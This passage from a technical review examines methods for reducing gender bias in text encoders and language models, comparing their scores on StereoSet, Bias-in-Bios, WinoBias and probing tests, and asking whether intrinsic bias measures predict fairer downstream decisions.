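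With this term, MABEL's SS improves from 56.92 to 55.38 and its LM falls from 84.80 to 83.55. But the comparison doesn't isolate the term's effect, because the scores for plain MABEL come from He and colleagues, while Xu and colleagues trained their version with batches of only 24. He and colleagues had found that reducing the batch size from 128 to 64 lowered LM by about two points, so the smaller batches might explain the drop in LM. Changing α between 10, 30 and 50 has almost no effect, with LM staying between 83.54 and 83.57 and SS between 55.38 and 55.63. Xu and colleagues don't report a run with α at zero, which would show how much of the improvement comes from the new term.

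The term seems to help less in their other experiments. It lowers SS by 0.97 points for ASE and 0.41 for BEC, and LM changes by less than 0.25 points in both. In the experiment with masked pronouns, it raises LM from 72.85 to 75.43 and lowers SS from 58.65 to 57.23. This is the clearest evidence that the term helps, although LM remains far below the original BERT's.

### The exchange rate in ICAT

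The table compares BERT-base after each of these methods, with ICAT for gender only.

| Method | LM | SS | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.17 | 60.28 | 66.86 |
| Context-Debias | 85.42 | 59.35 | 69.45 |
| ADEPT | 86.37 | 58.70 | 71.34 |
| MABEL | 84.80 | 56.92 | 73.07 |
| CCPA, three prompt vectors | 84.44 | 56.61 | 73.28 |
| TriCon-Fair | 82.89 | 55.68 | 73.5 |
| Park and colleagues | 81.22 | 54.16 | 74.45 |
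| MABEL with uniform alignment | 83.55 | 55.38 | 74.55 |

The methods after MABEL gain ICAT by moving SS closer to 50, but all of them have a lower LM than MABEL. At MABEL's scores, moving SS one point closer to 50 raises ICAT by 84.80 / 50 = 1.70 points, while losing one point of LM lowers it by only 43.08 / 50 = 0.86. A method can therefore lose nearly two points of LM for each point of SS it gains without lowering its ICAT. These methods' ICAT scores differ by at most 1.5 points and come from separate papers with different training set-ups.

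### Toxicity and faithfulness in generated summaries

StereoSet only tests whether a model can choose a sensible word, which is limited for models that write whole texts. In *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) instead measured how toxic generated summaries were and how accurately they preserved the main information in the source, known as faithfulness. They trained GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2 to summarise Reddit posts, using 18,000 pairs of posts and summaries.

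Their positives are alternative versions of a summary, produced by translating it into German, French or Spanish and back. Some negatives are toxic rewrites. Others contain factual errors, such as a wrong name or amount, or come from outputs in which GPT-2 had low confidence. The negatives therefore penalise both offensive and inaccurate summaries. The loss is

L = L_ce + 4 · L_cl

L_ce is the cross-entropy loss for predicting the next word. L_cl is a contrastive loss, and its weight rises by half if a batch contains toxic text. It compares summaries by the average vector of their named entities, such as people and places, because errors in these are a common form of unfaithfulness. Only 29% of the data contain an identified entity, and the published formula is undefined without one.

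The table compares the untreated models with two alternatives: training on gender-swapped text, and the contrastive method. Lower toxicity and higher faithfulness are better.

| Model | Toxicity: untreated | Swapped text | Contrastive | Faithfulness: untreated | Swapped text | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.048 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.118 | 0.061 | 0.136 |
| Phi-2 | 0.067 | 0.018 | 0.053 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.239 |
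| Llama 2 7B | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.325 |

The contrastive method improves both measures on all three models, but training on swapped text reduces toxicity three to six times as much. Some of that reduction may come from the models writing less, since an empty answer cannot be toxic. In one published example, the models trained on swapped text produced no summary. Korkmaz and colleagues do not report how often this happened with the Reddit posts.

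The contrastive method's reductions in toxicity are small compared with the variation between summaries. For GPT-2, the reduction is 0.007, while the standard deviation is about 0.16. If the summaries were independent, a difference of this size would need about 4,000 test posts to exceed twice its standard error. The paper does not give the size of the test set.

The large gains in faithfulness may come mostly from learning to summarise. The contrastive models, unlike the untreated ones, were trained on thousands of Reddit summaries. Korkmaz and colleagues never state that the other debiasing methods had the same training. Their examples show untreated models continuing or copying the post instead of summarising it. Training a model on the same summaries with only L_ce would separate the effect of this training from that of the contrastive loss, but they report no such run.

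They varied the weight of the contrastive loss, apparently on GPT-2, and the results give some evidence that the loss contributes. Faithfulness was 0.086 at a weight of 1, below that of untreated GPT-2, and rose to 0.136 at a weight of 4. Toxicity fell from 0.050 to 0.041 over the same range, but at weights of 8 and 16 it was higher than in the untreated model.

Korkmaz and colleagues tested the older debiasing methods on questions about facts and academic subjects, but they tested their own method only on the Reddit summaries. The experiment therefore also provides little evidence about the method's effect on general language ability or its benefits on other tasks. Lower toxicity does not necessarily mean less stereotyping, either.

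### Embedding models and current language models

In retrieval-augmented generation, an embedding model turns a question and a collection of documents into vectors and selects the documents closest to the question. A language model then writes an answer from those documents. If the embedding model favours documents about men, the answer may too, even if the language model is unbiased.

*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) fine-tunes the embedding model with a contrastive loss to control bias. GPT-4o-mini helps select the training documents by judging whether a text is about women or men, or whether it expresses liberal or conservative views. Training each embedding model took less than two hours on one graphics processor. Unlike FairFil, the method does not depend on a word list, so it can cover political leanings, for which a simple word swap would rarely work.

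An embedding model of this kind needs no language-modelling head, so head mismatch doesn't affect retrieval. Masked language modelling is also a less obvious safeguard, because the developer needs to preserve the distances between questions and relevant documents. Testing whether the model still finds the right documents would show how much debiasing harms retrieval more directly than StereoSet's LM score does.

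Linear methods are also still used on larger models. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) removes directions from the representations of BERT, Llama and Mistral, using textual profiles of people instead of labels for their sensitive attributes. Removing 50 directions gives the strongest debiasing, and the paper reports a trade-off between fairness and usefulness as the number varies. It also removes the same number of random directions as a control, and Cheng and colleagues' tests of FairFil had no control of this kind.

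## Whether debiased encoders lead to fairer decisions

SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are intrinsic tests, which examine an encoder on its own. Extrinsic tests check whether a program that uses the encoder treats groups differently, for example by overlooking qualified women more often than qualified men. Debiasing an encoder in advance makes sense only if better intrinsic scores lead to better extrinsic ones.

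### Biographies, inferences and pronouns

He et al. used three extrinsic tests. In Bias-in-Bios, a classifier predicts which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography, with the sentence that states the occupation removed. A biography might describe a woman called Nancy with experience in weight-loss surgery, patient support and diabetes, and the right answer is "nurse". A classifier that relies on gender might answer "surgeon" if the same text were about a man.

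The test compares true positive rates (TPR), here the share of people whom the classifier assigns to their actual occupation. There are two measures, one for everybody together and one for each occupation y separately:

overall gap = | TPR_men − TPR_women |

per-occupation gap = √[ (1/28) Σ_y ( TPR_men,y − TPR_women,y )² ]

The overall gap can be small even when accuracy differs greatly between men and women in the same occupation. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and male surgeons but only 70% of male nurses and female surgeons. If each gender is half nurses and half surgeons, the classifier is right for 80% of each gender, so the overall gap is zero even though the per-occupation gap is 0.20.

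Bias-NLI tests whether a model makes unwarranted inferences, such as concluding from "The accountant ate a bagel" that a man ate it. The correct label is always "neutral", so a model that labeled everything "neutral" would get a perfect score. The result is therefore meaningful only if the model is also good at ordinary inference.

WinoBias tests whether a program can identify whom a pronoun refers to. In "The developer argued with the designer because he did not like the design", "he" is the developer. This fits the stereotype, since the test treats developers as typically male and designers as typically female. In "The developer argued with the designer because his design cannot be implemented", "his" refers to the designer, which goes against the stereotype. Both are Type 1 sentences, which require knowledge of the world to resolve. In Type 2 sentences, such as "The secretary called the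 mover and asked her to come", grammar alone determines the referent. The score is F1, which combines the share of correct links that the program finds with the share of its links that are correct. The gap is the F1 on stereotypical sentences minus the F1 on the others.

### BERT, FairFil and MABEL compared

He and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder for the task and averaged the results over three runs. They again used their own version of FairFil, without the CLUB term, and kept its filter fixed during fine-tuning. For WinoBias, they trained the coreference models on OntoNotes, an ordinary dataset for that task.

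| Measure | BERT | FairFil | MABEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-in-Bios, accuracy (%) | 84.14 | 83.18 | 84.85 |
| Bias-in-Bios, overall gap (points) | 1.189 | 0.746 | 0.599 |
| Bias-in-Bios, per-occupation gap | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.132 |
| Bias-NLI, labelled "neutral" (%) | 87.9 | 88.3 | 97.7 |
| OntoNotes, F1 | 73.53 | 71.79 | 73.48 |
| WinoBias Type 1, stereotypical F1 | 86.57 | 85.77 | 84.93 |
| WinoBias Type 1, anti-stereotypical F1 | 53.96 | 53.24 | 61.21 |
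| WinoBias Type 1, gap | 32.79 | 32.43 | 23.73 |
| WinoBias Type 2, gap | 12.48 | 14.03 | 3.41 |

Bias-in-Bios results give the overall gap and the per-occupation gap in different units. BERT is right for 84.69% of men and 83.50% of women, so its overall gap of 1.189 is in percentage points. Its per-occupation gap of 0.144 is a fraction, equal to 14.4 points. MABEL halves the overall gap, which was already small, but lowers the much larger per-occupation gap only to 13.2 points. That reduction is about as large as the standard deviation between BERT's runs.

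FairFil brings no clear improvement on any of the three tests, although it roughly halved BERT's SEAT score. Its overall gap on Bias-in-Bios is 0.44 points smaller than BERT's, but the standard deviation across its runs is 0.41. On Bias-NLI, it beats BERT's share of "neutral" answers by 0.4 points, but its own share has a standard deviation of 7 points.

MABEL does much better than BERT on WinoBias, where its Type 1 gap is 9 points smaller, a difference several times the variation between runs. About four-fifths of the reduction comes from better performance on anti-stereotypical sentences and the rest from slightly worse performance on stereotypical ones. MABEL also does well on Bias-NLI, though part of that gain comes from its training on entailment pairs. It doesn't seem to overuse the "neutral" label, since its accuracy on MNLI, an ordinary inference task, is 84.5%, compared with 84.3%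 for BERT.

The fine-tuning data may be one reason for the uneven results. In biographies, gender helps predict the label because, for example, most nurses are women. Fine-tuning on biographies therefore rewards the association that debiasing had weakened. The datasets for the other two tests may reward it less, but He and colleagues did not measure this.

### Task-specific methods and their cost

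Methods that use the task's labels can reduce the per-occupation gap further. All the task-specific methods in this table also require gender labels. He and colleagues took the scores for these methods from earlier papers.

| Method | Type | Accuracy (%) | Per-occupation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | no debiasing | 84.14 | 0.144 |
| MABEL | task-agnostic | 84.85 | 0.132 |
| Contrastive loss on task labels | task-specific | 81.69 | 0.168 |
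| Adversarial training | task-specific | 81.10 | 0.126 |
| R-LACE | task-specific | 85.04 | 0.115 |
| GATE | task-specific | 80.50 | 0.111 |
| INLP | task-specific | 70.50 | 0.067 |

INLP halves the gap, but its accuracy is nearly 14 points below BERT's. R-LACE, which also removes linear directions, is both fairer and slightly more accurate than MABEL, so a large loss of accuracy is not inevitable. The losses in the table are approximate because the papers use separately collected copies of the biographies and some keep BERT frozen.

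In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) compared INLP with a classifier trained the same way but without debiasing. Both had an accuracy of 82.3%, but INLP reduced the per-occupation gap from 0.149 to 0.114. The researchers chose each method's settings using a combined measure of accuracy and fairness, which probably explains why INLP removed less bias and reduced accuracy less.

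### What fine-tuning does to bias

In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) tested whether debiasing survives fine-tuning. They debiased seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT with each of three non-contrastive methods: Context-Debias, further training on gender-swapped text, and further training with more dropout. All three lowered the intrinsic bias scores overall. After fine-tuning, bias was generally lower on a sentence-similarity test but higher on Bias-in-Bios and on an inference test similar to Bias-NLI.

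Task data can bring bias back in two ways. The texts may contain stereotypes, or the labels may add them. For example, "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" contain no stereotype, but an annotator adds one by marking the second sentence as following from the first. All three training sets also mention men more often than women. The imbalance is greatest in MNLI, with 139,575 masculine words and 55,588 feminine ones, and smallest in the sentence-similarity data. More models became more biased when trained on the more imbalanced datasets. But those datasets were also larger, with sizes across the three ranging from 5,700 to 392,700 examples, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of imbalance from that of the amount of training.

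Kaneko and colleagues also measured bias every 500 steps while fine-tuning BERT-base and RoBERTa-large. They found that bias rose on every task, with or without earlier debiasing, and concluded that the models relearn it. But part of the rise may come from the models getting better at the task, since a classifier that has learned little treats everyone almost alike, and differences between groups can appear as it improves.

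In He and colleagues' tests with frozen encoders, the per-occupation gap was 0.200 for BERT, 0.159 for MABEL and 0.225 for FairFil. Fine-tuning lowered all three gaps, but it also erased most of the benefit of debiasing, reducing MABEL's advantage over BERT from 0.041 to 0.012. FairFil's gap was larger than BERT's even with frozen encoders, so fine-tuning can't be the only reason for its poor results.

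### Weak correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic tests

If intrinsic tests predicted fairness, intrinsic and extrinsic scores would rank encoders in roughly the same order. Kaneko and colleagues checked this on their 28 models using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Each cell gives τ first for the intrinsic score measured before fine-tuning, then for the score measured after. AULA is a measure like CrowS-Pairs but does not mask any words.

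| Extrinsic test | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-in-Bios | −0.02, 0.24 | −0.17, −0.17 | −0.20, 0.11 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.53, 0.38 | −0.08, 0.12 | 0.24, 0.13 |
| Inference | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.16, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.17 |

The highest value, 0.53, means the two tests put about 77% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Only three of the 18 values are statistically significant, and none of those is for Bias-in-Bios. The 28 models are four versions each of seven encoders, so they provide less evidence than 28 independent models would.

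Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, had found similar results for older word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. They made embeddings more or less biased, measured each version with WEAT (the word-level test on which SEAT is based), and then trained systems on it to resolve pronouns or detect hate speech. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, they found no consistent correlation between WEAT scores and bias in the trained systems. WEAT was moderately correlated with the WinoBias gap for one type of embedding, word2vec, but not for another, fastText. In English hate speech detection, the correlation for recall was positive when they altered the finished embeddings and negative when they altered the training text.

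Some of these failures may occur because the tests use different words. WEAT might measure associations with careers, for example, while the application depends on other words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the extrinsic tests. WEAT scores then had a moderate to high correlation with WinoBias, but still little or no correlation with hate speech detection. The WinoBias gap was about 10 points even when the WEAT score was zero.

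*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows that the correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias depends heavily on the dataset. The two had correlated strongly in an earlier experiment that measured both on the same dataset. When the researchers computed the intrinsic measure on WinoBias instead, it explained only 2.5% of the variance in extrinsic bias. A developer who debiases an encoder before choosing its task cannot measure intrinsic bias on that task's dataset.

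### Fair representations without fair predictions

Shen and colleagues tested a closer relationship by measuring leakage instead of a general bias score. Leakage is how accurately a small nonlinear network can recover the sensitive attribute from a classifier's internal vectors. The study compared an ordinary classifier with seven debiasing methods on Bias-in-Bios and the skewed collection of tweets from the team's earlier work. Both gaps in the table are root mean squares of the TPR differences, in percentage points. With groups of equal size, leakage of 50% would be chance level.

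| Method | Tweets: leakage (%) | Tweets: gap | Biographies: leakage (%) | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 87.9 | 38.8 | 98.0 | 14.9 |
| INLP | 86.7 | 14.4 | 97.6 | 11.4 |
| Adversarial training | 78.8 | 9.6 | 88.6 | 9.4 |
| GATE | 100.0 | 9.9 | 100.0 | 9.6 |
| FairBatch | 88.4 | 9.4 | 98.0 | 10.5 |
| EOGLB | 85.7 | 9.9 | 97.2 | 11.6 |
| Contrastive, for equal selection rates | 54.2 | 11.9 | 76.3 | 15.7 |
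| Contrastive, for equal TPR | 80.1 | 15.9 | 84.9 | 14.8 |

GATE trains on balanced data and gives the classifier the sensitive attribute directly, so its leakage is 100%, yet its gaps are among the smallest. FairBatch and EOGLB, which adjust how much each training example counts, shrink the gap but leave leakage almost unchanged. On the biographies, the contrastive method for equal selection rates has the lowest leakage but the largest gap.

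The correlation between fair representations and fair predictions was 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. Shen and colleagues calculated these values by fitting a distribution to five runs of each method and drawing 20,000 samples from each of five groups of methods. The samples add no evidence beyond those runs, so the exact values depend heavily on which methods they included. GATE alone shows that fair predictions don't require fair representations.

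The experiment does not show what complete removal would do, since even the best contrastive method leaves gender 76.3% recoverable from the biographies. There is also a theoretical reason not to expect the gap to closely track how much gender information is removed. The gap measures the difference in error rates between men and women in the same occupation, and embeddings independent of gender can still make those rates very unequal, as in the earlier example of nurses and engineers.

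The contrastive method for equal TPR compares people within the same occupation, so it should avoid this problem, but it barely narrowed the gap on the biographies. Shen and colleagues suspect that 28 occupations are too many for a contrastive loss. Their methods offered one of the best combinations of accuracy and fairness with two occupations, but the worst with eight.

### Evidence that debiasing can transfer

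*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion. It reduces bias in one model, then fine-tunes that model for other tasks without further debiasing. The paper reports that the benefits carried over in experiments on hate speech, toxicity, occupations and pronouns. Debiasing directly for the final task reduced bias more, and the paper warns that developers still need to test for bias in that task. Kaneko and colleagues object that the evidence on gender came from a single language model and two datasets.

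*How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) compared debiasing the encoder with debiasing the task data, using BERT-large and ALBERT-large on Bias-in-Bios and a toxicity dataset. Debiasing only the encoder, with Sent-Debias, Context-Debias or pretraining on gender-swapped text, did not significantly reduce the difference in true positive rate between genders. Deleting gendered words and names from the task's training texts did reduce it, and so did adding gender-swapped copies of those texts. The difference was smallest when swapped text was used in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so debiasing an encoder can still help once the task data no longer associate gender with the labels.

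Tokpo et al. also measured counterfactual fairness, the average change in a prediction when they swapped the gendered words in a biography. Sent-Debias was the only encoder method that significantly improved it. FairFil's training on gender-swapped pairs has a similar aim, so contrastive debiasing might improve counterfactual fairness more than it reduces differences in TPR. He et al. did not test this.

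### Recovering gender from debiased encoders

Tokpo and colleagues also tested whether debiasing removes gender associations or only hides them. They trained a linear classifier, known as a probe, to distinguish the vectors of female words such as "she" and "woman" from those of male words such as "he" and "man". They then applied it to the vectors of stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer" in sentences without gendered words. If the probe classifies "nurse" as female, the vector still contains the association.

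The probe's predictions for Sent-Debias had the lowest confidence of the methods tested, but they matched the stereotypes most often. On ALBERT-large, the probe was almost as accurate after Sent-Debias as it was on the original encoder. Sent-Debias had therefore weakened the associations without reversing or erasing them. A 51% probability that "nurse" is female still gives the stereotypical answer, and a later classifier can amplify a weak signal by giving it a larger weight.

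The most detailed probing study is *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, presented at the TrustNLP workshop in 2025. It covers BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and JINA Embeddings, a newer family of encoders used for document retrieval. It uses minimum description length probing, which measures how many bits it takes to transmit the gender labels of the Bias-in-Bios biographies to someone who already has the encoder's vectors.

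The sender transmits the labels in blocks. No probe has been trained before the first block, so each label in it takes one bit. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so one predicted with 99% probability takes 0.014 bits. Compression is the number of bits needed without a probe divided by the number actually used. The paper's formula has this ratio upside down, but in its results a higher value means more gender information. Unlike accuracy, compression is also higher when the probe needs fewer examples.

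The table gives the results for the last layer of BERT-large, with the average cost per label calculated from the compression.

| Version of BERT-large | Compression | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.08 | 0.043 |
| Retrained on gender-swapped text | 11.98 | 0.083 |
| Further training on gender-swapped text after pretraining | 20.34 | 0.049 |

Retraining halved the compression, the largest reduction in the study. Even so, 0.083 bits per label is about what a probe would need if it were right 99% of the time and assigned each answer 99% probability. The other methods reduced it less, and further training with more dropout raised the compression for BERT-base from 23.47 to 24.63. The study did not test a contrastive method.

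Pronouns in a biography usually indicate the person's gender, and an encoder that represents the text accurately should record it, so high compression is not necessarily a sign of bias. Tokpo and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by probing with sentences that contain no gendered words.

The 2025 study also found that fine-tuning for occupation prediction sharply reduced the gender information in the encoders, often to less than in a network fine-tuned from random weights. This seems to contradict Kaneko and colleagues' finding that models relearn bias. The 2025 study suggests that the remaining bias comes mainly from the classifier on top. A classifier can treat people differently by gender only if the vectors it receives contain some gender information, but very little is enough, so an encoder can lose nearly all of it and still lead to unfair decisions.

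### Why a failed probe proves little

A linear probe can fail to detect gender even when gender is fully recoverable. Suppose a debiased encoder represents women as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often, and men as (1, −1) or (−1, 1) equally often. The average is (0, 0) for both genders, so logistic regression, the usual linear probe, assigns everyone a 50% probability of being a woman. But the product of the two entries is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and a network with a hidden layer can learn that rule.

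In practice, INLP leaves behind information that nonlinear networks can recover. Shen and colleagues' nonlinear network still identified the dialect of the tweets' authors 86.7% of the time after INLP, compared with 87.9% without it. They found that nonlinear networks generally recovered more than linear ones, and treat their results as lower bounds because a better network might recover more.

Removing information that a probe can detect may also make an encoder worse at its main task. Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, trained an encoder contrastively to recognise speakers from voice recordings. A linear probe identified gender with about 90% accuracy, while always answering "male" would have scored 80%. They then added adversarial training to remove gender, age and accent. At the weakest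 setting, the encoder rated two recordings of one speaker as more similar than recordings of two different speakers about 83% of the time. At the strongest setting, this fell to 62%, where chance is 50%. Gender is part of what makes a voice recognisable, so removing it may harm speaker recognition more than it would harm most language tasks.

### Disagreement between bias tests

Intrinsic tests also often disagree with one another. Tokpo and colleagues compared SEAT with a test of how much more likely BERT-large is to fill a blank before an occupation with "he" than with "she". Context-Debias greatly improved the SEAT score but worsened the other score, while Sent-Debias did the reverse. Either method could therefore look like a success or a failure if a paper reported only one of these tests.

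A model can also improve on StereoSet while getting worse on CrowS-Pairs. In the 2025 probing study, further training of BERT-large on gender-swapped text improved its ICAT score on StereoSet from 63.99 to 69.14 but moved its CrowS-Pairs score from 55.34 to 56.87, further from the neutral value of 50. Results for the same method can also differ between papers. Training BERT-base on gender-swapped text raised ICAT by 11 points in that study, but by only 0.25 in the results that He and colleagues cite.

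Kaneko and colleagues identify weaknesses in how StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs compute their scores. On StereoSet, a model may give a word a higher score just because it is common. The original CrowS-Pairs calculation avoids this, but it hides each word it scores, which removes information the model could use for its prediction.

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models on Bias-in-Bios and found that a variant of WEAT correlated strongly with the results, while CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. The choice of template sentences and vectors also affected the correlations. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) observes that researchers increasingly treat bias as a family of measurements that depend on context.

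Extrinsic tests also have limits. He et al. note criticism that WinoBias, like StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, does not state clearly enough what it assumes about stereotypes. But extrinsic tests are closer to real decisions than intrinsic tests are, and Goldfarb-Tarrant et al. recommend testing the application itself even in research on embeddings.

### When an application needs gender

Inference, like pronoun resolution, can require gender information. An inference system must recognise that "A boy is playing football" does not imply "A girl is playing football". An encoder that ignored gender could get this wrong, and Bias-NLI would not reveal the error, because it contains only pairs of an occupation and a gendered word.

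FairFil's results on pronouns may reflect such a loss. Its F1 fell by 1.7 points on OntoNotes and by 4.8 points on the anti-stereotypical Type 2 sentences of WinoBias, where grammar alone can resolve the pronoun. Losing grammatical information would have the same effect, so the results do not show which kind of information the filter removed.

General benchmarks can miss this damage. Meade and colleagues concluded that debiasing has little effect on language understanding tasks, but few sentences in a typical benchmark may contain gendered words. If 5% do, and accuracy on those falls by 10 points, average accuracy falls by only half a point. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) therefore evaluated debiased models on the parts of many benchmarks that contain female, male or stereotypical words. On every task, the usual evaluation underestimated the effect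 of debiasing.

Gender information can make decisions fairer. GATE, which receives the sensitive attribute as an input, was the most accurate of Shen and colleagues' eight methods on both datasets. Its gap on the biographies was about a third smaller than the ordinary classifier's. Developers can use GATE only where collecting people's gender and using it in decisions is legal and acceptable.
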